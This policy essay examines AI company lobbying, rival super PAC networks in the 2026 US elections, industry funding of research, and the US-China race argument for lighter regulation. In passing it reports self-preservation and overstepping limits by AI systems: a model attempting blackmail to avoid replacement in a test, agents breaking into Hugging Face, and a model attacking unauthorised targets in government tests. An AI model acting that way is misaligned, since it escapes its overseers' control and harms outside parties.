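Companies that lobby the federal government must report what they spent each quarter. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). (The headline's $7.5 million comes from a watchdog group. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million, and they don't all use the same accounting method.)

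Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying. Fortune reports that Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent $5.9 million in the third.

Lobbying by AI developers is growing fast from a low base. Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which relays a Financial Times story. Over the same six months, 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41 million, only 8 percent more than a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). Issue One also found that six of the companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, more than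 one for every two members of Congress.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a much higher figure, almost $130 million for AI-related lobbying in 2025. But a lobbying report gives only a total for the quarter and a list of subjects, not how much the company spent on each. Anthropic's third-quarter list included children's online safety, export controls and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's included safety oversight, tests of its models' hacking abilities and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Meta's much larger total presumably includes a good deal of lobbying unrelated to AI.

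These sums are tiny compared with what the companies have at stake. Anthropic spent about one dollar on federal lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue in the third quarter. If lobbying reliably bought favourable laws, a company with so much to gain would presumably spend far more on it. Money may not be what limits a company's influence. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing would seem rude, and an official who wants to understand a new model has few people to ask besides its developer. Federal lobbying reports also leave out most of what companies spend on advertising, think tanks and elections.

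### Two super PACs

Elections drew far more money. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in 2026. Super PACs are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network that started in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Its backers include Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Public First, another network, wants stricter rules. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it, and Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the group in February 2026. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so a candidate can take its help without appearing to side with the other party. Super PACs have to name their donors, but Public First also includes a nonprofit that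 doesn't have to.

NDTV Profit published these results shortly after the election:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Of those, how many won | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The winning candidates backed by Public First included Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who unexpectedly lost a Senate race in South Carolina.

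Both networks were among the largest single-issue groups, but others spent more. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million. Elon Musk, who has many interests besides xAI, spent more than $445 million, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks combined.

### The Alex Bores primary

The most expensive direct fight between the two networks was over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who sponsored the state's RAISE Act. He was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, in a district so heavily Democratic that the party's June primary would effectively decide the election.

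Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November 2025, while New York's governor was still deciding what to do with his bill. It later spent $8 million against him. Some of its ads were about immigration rather than AI, and attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company whose customers include the US immigration enforcement agency. Public First spent $15 million to help him, close to a quarter of its total election spending, but he lost.

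His side had nearly twice as much outside money as his opponents, so his defeat doesn't show that money decided the race, though his opponents could still claim that they had made an example of him. Some voters may have preferred one of the several other candidates. The attacks on him also weren't all about AI, so we can't infer much from his defeat about what Manhattan Democrats think of AI regulation.

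The spending may have been aimed partly at other politicians. A state legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act could now expect $8 million in hostile advertising if she later ran for Congress, though she could also expect a rich group to defend her.

The victory later cost Leading the Future donations. NDTV Profit reports that the race mobilised supporters of AI safety, and that OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of $25 million. He had already given the same amount earlier in the year. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said he wouldn't donate again. Leading the Future had announced commitments of $140 million at the start of the campaign, but Brockman's withdrawal shows that commitments don't always become donations.

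### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won at least 85 percent of their races, and Public First's won 59 percent. These win rates are weak evidence of which network had more effect, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway.

Suppose one group backs 36 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and 12 who each have a 50 percent chance, and its money makes no difference to any of them. It can still expect about 41 wins out of 48. A second group backs 17 candidates in even races and raises each one's chance from 50 to 60 percent. It can expect about 10 wins. The second group has the worse record, but it has changed one or two results and the first group has changed none. (I have chosen these chances to reproduce the actual totals, so they say nothing about what the two networks really achieved.)

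To measure the money's effect, researchers would need to know how each race would have gone without it. It would help to have polls from before the advertising started and to compare races a network entered with similar races it didn't. Researchers would also have to look at primaries separately, because any particular Democrat can lose the primary even in a seat that is safe for the party, such as Wiener's in San Francisco.

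Money spent on a safe candidate may buy gratitude or at least a meeting, but it doesn't always buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and supported state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, is closer to the group's position, but he may have held those views before the group backed him.

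Politicians who believe a super PAC can defeat them may also vote as it wants, even if it spends nothing and they overestimate its power. Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, a commentary from October 2025, argued that Fairshake owed its reputation mostly to marketing and that the evidence it had swung elections was weak. In 2026, politicians had some reason to doubt that reputation. According to NDTV Profit, Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective said that members of Congress would be more afraid of voters, who were worried about AI, than of the industry's money.

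Opponents of regulation also need fewer votes in Congress than its supporters do. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so 41 senators can block one. The same threshold also hinders the group's backers, who want Congress to pass a law overriding state rules. If Congress passes nothing, the rules in California and New York stay in force.

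### One industry or several?

Public First, which wanted more regulation, outspent Leading the Future in the election and got much of its money from people in the AI industry. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action and who, Infobae reports, complained in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

The split makes it hard to speak of a single industry interest. A rule that requires outside testing costs less for a developer that already pays for it than for one that doesn't. An investor in hundreds of start-ups may fear rules that a large developer could easily comply with. People inside one company can disagree too. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules in September. A few months earlier, its president had financed the campaign against the author of a state law on much the same subject, and OpenAI employees had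 objected to his donations.

Anthropic may be spending this money because it thinks regulation would prevent disasters, or because it expects the rules to hurt its rivals more than itself. The same donation would serve both purposes. Either way, legislators hear from well-financed people on both sides, so they are less likely to mistake one company's wishes for the view of the whole industry.

This protection works only where the companies disagree. Both networks want the United States to keep building advanced AI, and neither was set up to support a ban on superintelligence like the one Senator Sanders proposes. Developers probably also all want cheap electricity and large government contracts. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that companies were lobbying as much for government support as against regulation. No rival company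 has a reason to fund the other side on those subjects, so the industry's influence may be greatest where the public fights about AI safety are least visible.

### Does funding change what researchers find?

Officials who distrust lobbyists may turn to university researchers, who often have ties to the same companies. Tobacco research provides a benchmark for how much such ties can matter. In a 1998 JAMA article, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of research on whether secondhand smoke is harmful. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94 percent) concluded that it wasn't, compared with 10 of the 75 other reviews (13 percent). When Barnes and Bero accounted for each review's quality, peer-review status, topic and year, only ties to the industry predicted the conclusion.

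Even such a large gap doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies could have found scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write more. A former staffer told Wei and colleagues that technology companies likewise support people who sincerely agree with them. But readers of the reviews would have been misled either way, because the industry's money would still have led to more reviews that took its side.

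Ties between AI researchers and technology companies are common. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) looked up 135 computer science professors who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 83 whose funding it could determine, 48 (58 percent) had received money from a large technology company at some point. The share for all 135 could be anywhere from 36 to 74 percent, depending on how many of the other 52 had received such money. Among 33 professors who worked on the ethics of AI, 32 had some financial tie to such a company, counting past jobs and internships as well as funding.

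Those were four leading universities, where companies are especially keen to recruit. Maarten Bosten and Bennett Kleinberg took a wider sample in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research on how computers process language, the field that produced chatbots. About 28 percent of the papers had at least one author from industry, and in 2024 more than a third did. Bosten and Kleinberg use a broad definition of conflict of interest that includes every such paper. If a Google engineer helps to write a paper about translation, her employer has a stake in the subject, but that doesn't mean her results are wrong.

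Neither study compares the conclusions of researchers with and without industry ties. No study appears to have made that comparison for AI risk, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking, so nobody has shown that funding changes findings about whether AI is dangerous. The closest evidence is the AI Impacts survey, in which industry and academic researchers gave the same median risk of extinction, but it measured opinions rather than published results.

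Researchers could carry out the missing study by having readers sort several hundred papers on AI risk by conclusion, without knowing who wrote them, while other people traced the funding. The comparison would have to include papers funded by foundations that worry about AI risk, such as Open Philanthropy. The results would be harder to interpret than those of the smoking study. Medical researchers now agree that passive smoking is harmful, so a review that denied it was wrong. Researchers don't agree on the chance that AI will escape human control, so a difference in conclusions between papers with different funders wouldn't show which papers were biased.

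Funding could also affect which questions researchers ask, even if their answers are correct. Experiments on the largest models need computers that few universities can afford, and one expert told Wei and colleagues that researchers who borrow a company's equipment tend to do work that is useful to the company. Sound research on making chatbots more polite, for example, wouldn't help officials understand surveillance. Birhane and colleagues point out that technology companies also sponsor the main AI ethics conferences. Their paper and the one by Wei and colleagues both appeared at such conferences, so sponsorship hasn't kept these critics out.

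### When companies publish bad news about themselves

Unlike the tobacco companies, AI companies publish much that makes their products look dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 usually tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair in an invented scenario where he was about to replace it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face. Legislators and critics have used such reports to argue for regulation. These disclosures are evidence that a commercial stake does not always lead a company to hide bad results.

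An AI developer's report of bad behavior by its own model is weaker evidence of honesty than a cigarette company's announcement that its product caused cancer would be, because the cigarette company could only lose by making it. A business that wants help with its accounts is unlikely to be put off by a report of blackmail in a fictional office, and may trust the developer more for having tested for it. Such reports can also make a model seem powerful. They are more convincing when publishing them hurts the company, for example by delaying a release or leading to a lawsuit.

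Companies also choose which results to release, as Casper and colleagues warn. For example, if a developer runs 100 safety tests, gets ten alarming results and publishes only the four it has already fixed, readers will see four frank reports and won't know about the other six. OpenAI's silence about the hijacked German website is a real case of this kind of omission.

Medical researchers register a trial before it begins so that others will notice if the results never appear. An AI company could similarly give an outside evaluator a list of its planned safety tests and let the evaluator publish whatever it finds. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host could fill this role if their contracts let them publish without the company's permission.

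## How does rivalry with China affect which risks governments accept?

If an outside evaluator found that a new model was dangerous, a government would still have to decide whether to stop its release. Many officials in Washington think that stopping it could be dangerous too, because China would take the lead. This race argument can persuade people who own no AI shares and distrust AI companies, since it appeals to national security and not to anyone's profit. It has four premises:

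- A large enough lead in AI would give a country a decisive advantage over all others.
- The leading country could keep its lead.
- Regulation would slow the leader down enough to matter.
- A Chinese victory would be worse than the added risk of hurrying.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines a similar list in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments give up safety rules to win and plan to deal with the risks afterwards.

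### The case for hurrying

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to Nover's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). He said that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He also cited security, saying that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, surveillance and propaganda. The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not.

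The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the country is in a race for "global dominance", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws and getting AI into government faster. But it also calls for government tests of advanced models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and stricter enforcement of export controls on chips, so the government evidently thought some precautions were compatible with winning the race.

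AI companies had urged the White House to take this direction. In its submission to the plan, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that state laws could undermine national security. Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition, and asked for federal law to override state AI laws. Anthropic also endorsed American "dominance" in its submission, though it wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

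Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of the argument that should appeal to people who worry about accidents. He wrote in a 2024 essay that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, too, the leader can take more precautions the further ahead it is. If Aschenbrenner is right, a rule that delays American companies today could leave them less time for safety later, when the systems are more dangerous.

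### How much risk is a month worth?

The argument can work even if its premises are uncertain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the United States could be anywhere from 4 months behind China to 12 months ahead when the decisive AI system arrives, with every point equally likely. China then has a 25 percent chance of building it first. A safety rule that delays American developers by a month raises this to about 31 percent.

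Suppose also that getting there first has a 40 percent chance of being decisive, and that a decisive Chinese victory would be half as bad as human extinction. The delay is then as bad as adding 1.25 percentage points to the risk of extinction (6.25 × 0.4 × 0.5), and the rule is worth having if it lowers that risk by more than this. A rule that causes a week's delay would have to lower the risk by about 0.3 points, and one that causes a six-month delay would have to lower it by 7.5 points.

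So even a firm believer in the race should accept a quick safety check that reduces the risk a little, and could reasonably reject a slow one that reduces it no further. The example also assumes that the delay doesn't affect China. If Chinese developers learn by copying American models, slowing American developers also slows Chinese ones, and the lead shrinks by less than a month.

### Would a lead be decisive, and would it last?

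The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would allow "complete world domination" (*Counter considerations on AI arms races*). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers in such an advantage think a country could gain it. AI systems would take over AI research, so the leader would improve faster than everyone else and the gap would keep growing. The leader's systems would then design better weapons, cyberattacks and missile defences, perhaps good enough to make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. The leader could then disarm its rivals easily. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might be enough.

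The closest precedent for winning an AI race is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, which the United States could neither keep nor use to control the world. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes this comparison and predicts that Chinese laboratories would follow closely behind any American superintelligence. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Unlike atomic bombs, though, AI systems can help to build their successors, and they already do much of the programming.

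Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear within months. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Knowledge spreads because developers publish models, researchers change jobs and thieves steal secrets, as when an intruder took details of OpenAI's work in 2023.

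His figures are now old, and they may have made the gap look smaller than it was. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year, but when the best models get most of the answers right, an exam can't show how much better one is. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models on many tests, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of other leading open Chinese models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Xiaomi's score is about a fifth lower, which is a substantial gap, but it doesn't prove that the gap has grown since February 2025, because the index and Chatbot Arena measure different things.

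Anthropic told investors in a pitch deck, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In early September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were level at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. The prediction could still come true, but Anthropic had an obvious reason to make it because it was raising money.

None of this settles what would happen if AI systems took over AI research completely. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor and one of the best-known critics of the race argument, accepts that AI might reach a point where the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. Abiri's evidence about chatbots can't rule that out, but it is much better evidence against rushing to gain a few months now, when rivals can still catch up.

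### How much do rules slow a developer down?

How much a safety rule would weaken America's position against China depends on the rule. A disclosure law such as California's SB 53 takes some work to follow but hardly delays a model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* rests its case mainly on America's advantage in computing power, which largely determines how good a model is. If American developers have ten times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals and spend 2 percent of it on required tests, they still have 9.8 times as much. Delays would probably set them back more than testing, since a licence that took officials a year to approve could use up the whole lead.

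Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation can make developers faster, but much of his evidence doesn't show this. IBM reported that it cut the time it needed to clear data for use by more than half, but it did so by adopting industry standards, not by obeying a regulator. In Britain, a financial regulator's special programme for new products cut approval times by 40 percent compared with its usual process. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. The British and American cases show that a fast regulator is better than a slow one, not that companies move faster with a regulator than without one. Abiri also presents a survey as early evidence on AI regulation, but the survey was about investment in digital assets.

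Abiri is more convincing when he argues that companies can plan around clear rules with deadlines more easily than around unpredictable enforcement. He also corrects the common belief that China doesn't burden its AI companies with regulation. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, Ernie, for about six months while regulators assessed it. Yet in January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, suggested that China would obviously not burden its own AI companies as President Biden's executive order had burdened American ones. Ernie's delay supports Abiri's point that China regulates AI, but it weakens his claim that regulation needn't cause much delay.

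### Is China in the same race?

Chinese companies that offer generative AI to the public must register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Beijing also considered growth, and dropped a plan for blanket licensing before these rules took effect in 2023. It has since added others, including rules on human-like AI services that came into force in July 2026. Before they did, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable customised human-like agents, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*. Chinese leaders are clearly willing to slow their companies down to control what people read and talk to, but it is less clear whether they would do so to prevent an AI catastrophe.

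Ó hÉigeartaigh states his view of China's aims in the title of his article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Transformer reports that China's main national AI strategy, AI+, focuses on spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. A state project to build AGI would need central control of computing power, and the government has made no concerted move to establish it.

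In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. This is an overstatement if it means that Americans invented the rivalry. In 2017 China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and in 2018 President Xi Jinping told officials to seize the high ground in core AI technologies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though they have far less to spend than US companies. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

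China's apparent restraint may also come from a shortage of chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the reason, more chips could change their plans. A published strategy also wouldn't mention a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't obviously racing "at any rate in public".

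Several of the critics also depend on one another. Transformer's article draws heavily on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, Rendall and colleagues quote him on American motives, and Abiri cites him on Baidu's delay. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. (Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic, which has itself promoted the race argument.)

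Americans have overestimated a rival before. In the late 1950s, Air Force officials and politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The Air Force and its contractors stood to gain from a larger missile programme, and the claim was hard to check. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped persuade US intelligence that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. The United States was ahead, and it went on to build about 1,000 long-range missiles. By around 1970, the Soviet Union had more.

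Americans can judge Chinese AI more accurately than they could judge Soviet missiles, because anyone can download and test many of the Chinese models. They know much less about what China's leaders intend, and what Americans say can influence those intentions. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line about dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

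### Would a Chinese victory be worse than an accident?

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries three risks. The United States could lose. A country that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage could start a war to prevent it, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Or the winner could lose control of its system, in which case everyone would lose.

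They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead over China to make AI safe, which assumes that China would not attack before the United States won and that the American government would use its lead that way. They see little sign that the current administration cares whether a superintelligence would share human goals. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* similarly notes that people fear both countries might use automated surveillance and armed drones to entrench those in power.

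A person could accept all this and still think a Chinese victory is the greater danger. A government with superintelligent surveillance might never fall, and many people would take some risk of extinction to avoid living under it. In the invented example, someone who thinks Chinese domination is as bad as extinction would accept a month's delay only if it reduced extinction risk by at least 2.5 percentage points, instead of 1.25. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

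Rendall and colleagues don't estimate how much danger haste adds, so the three risks they describe aren't enough to show that this danger outweighs the danger of losing. Their argument for cooperation on safety research is stronger. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authority. The United States and China could share ways of keeping AI under control for the same reason, while competing over almost everything else.

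### What chip sales reveal

Someone who fears that China will win the AI race should want to keep it from getting the best chips, even if doing so has downsides. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China. The restrictions reduced American chipmakers' sales, so they are good evidence that the officials behind them believed China could win.

The Trump administration has been less consistent. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Nvidia, which had designed the chip to comply with earlier limits, expected to lose $8 billion in sales in one quarter. By August the administration was willing to license sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent share. Beijing had discouraged Chinese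 companies from buying the H20. In its August 2026 forecast, Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*.

Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", Transformer reports. The best reason for its view is that Chinese companies that can't buy American chips will learn to make their own or manage with fewer. DeepSeek trained a highly competitive model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. But Nvidia stands to earn billions from selling chips to China, so its opinion is weak evidence about whether controls work.

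Anthropic has argued for tighter export controls on chips, and Dario Amodei has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. This fits his stated beliefs, but it also fits his company's interests, because Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic may have lost some goodwill at the White House and at Nvidia, its supplier and shareholder, by taking this position.

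OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. In its 2025 submission, it proposed keeping restrictions on China but loosening them for friendly countries, where it hoped to expand. That August its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters he doubted that chip controls would work, even though they would hold back OpenAI's competitors as well. He may have believed this, or he may have wanted to stay on good terms with an administration that was relaxing the controls.

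The clearest mismatch is between two groups tied to Meta. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which warned in 2025 that a patchwork of state AI laws would let China surge ahead. A trade association that represents Meta, Amazon and Microsoft has resisted tighter chip controls. Both positions favor fewer restrictions on American companies, but only the first is based on alarm about China's progress. Meta may not agree with the trade association on everything.

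Officials can reconcile selling chips to China with racing against it by redefining victory. Sacks has said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". In an article for Phenomenal World (2025), Brian J. Chen describes the same shift from withholding chips to exporting American chips and models, and attributes it partly to companies looking for profits abroad. Selling chips to China makes sense if the race is for customers, but the United States would then lose only sales and influence if it lost the race, which is far less bad than extinction. A government that justifies the sales this way can't consistently ask its citizens to accept a risk of catastrophe on the grounds that the race is for world domination.

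Companies have used rivalry with China to argue against restrictions and for government funding. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition could leave Americans behind their Chinese competitors. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions from the government, according to a New Yorker story that Transformer cites. One official later decided that this was just a sales pitch.

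Senators often heard about AI from people with a stake in it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses came from the technology industry, and Leach finds that participants dismissed other approaches to regulation as everything from infeasible to anti-American. That explains how the argument about rivalry with China could spread without much challenge, but the witnesses may have sincerely believed it.

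How well a company protects its own models would be a more revealing test of whether it fears China, because security is expensive and theft can quickly eliminate its lead. A company that fears China should pay for strong protection against spies before it asks for relief from safety rules.

### What governments have changed

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after Vance's speech in Paris. The government said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or freedom of speech. The United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months later. The British institute kept looking for dangerous behaviour, although its new name sounds like a concession to Washington. In September 2026 it reported that an early version of GPT-6 Astra, running without OpenAI's safeguards against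 hacking, had attacked unauthorised targets in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

The European Union has delayed part of its AI Act, citing competitiveness. Duties for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. Under a law that took effect on 27 July, most of them will begin in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. European officials also had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The separate rules on catastrophic risks were already in force. The delay therefore shows that the EU accepted more risk of unfair or faulty decisions, but it is weak evidence of how much risk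 of catastrophe the EU would accept.

President Trump has linked speed to rivalry more directly. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He was rejecting a slowdown that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, were by then calling for. He may believe that a slowdown would benefit China. He also has growth figures to think about, and the race argument lets him defend investment as a matter of national security.

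Trump has nonetheless agreed to talk to China. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement. The next exchange was due by November.

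The day after the American announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. He signed the voluntary White House Accord the same day. These positions are compatible with the agreement between the United States and China, because the two governments agreed to talk but not to limit what either may build. An incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power station without anyone's orders, American officials could use the channel to tell Beijing quickly that it wasn't an attack, though Beijing would need some reason to believe them.

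## Are the warnings self-interested too, and how much should a stake count?

Leading AI developers had asked for the slowdown that Trump rejected in September 2026. Companies seldom ask a government to hold them back, but critics argue that the developers' warnings are good for business. They say that talk of catastrophe makes the product sound powerful, draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, and invites rules that only a large company can afford to follow. If the critics are right, a developer's warnings deserve as much suspicion as its reassurances.

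### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle took a government job reviewing proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that businesses didn't always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would succeed in removing the rules. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why, with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them too, because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. Yandle thinks that industries often want regulators to protect them from competition and new technology, and that a carefully designed rule can do this while the public believes it serves only the public interest.

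The theory explains who supports a law, not whether the law is good, so the Baptists can be sincere and right about drink. Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999).

Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" idea to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open models. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, he writes, reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks, but the banks took over the reform and are now much larger. According to Fortune (2023), he said on a podcast the next month that an AI business would end up needing "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs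 people".

The bank example is weaker than it looks, because some of the banks' growth came from rescues during the crisis. JPMorgan, for instance, bought two failing rivals in 2008, two years before the reform passed.

An AI company also differs from a bootlegger in that it has to obey the rules it supports, whereas the bootlegger profits from the Sunday law by ignoring it. The company gains only if those rules hurt its competitors more. Suppose a rule costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with $80 billion in revenue takes in that much in about two hours, but a start-up with $10 million in revenue would go out of business. If the large company made more than $20 million from the start-up's former customers, it would come out ahead. If the rule exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, only the large company would pay.

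One way to test the charge of self-interest is to check which developers a bill covers. SB 53 and the federal bill that Anthropic drafted both exempt most small developers, so they would be a poor way to keep start-ups out, though they could still give large developers an advantage over mid-sized ones.

Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need to be considered too. His main answer to the risk argument is that AI is a machine that doesn't want anything and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. But a system doesn't have to be alive to do damage while pursuing a task that somebody gave it, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

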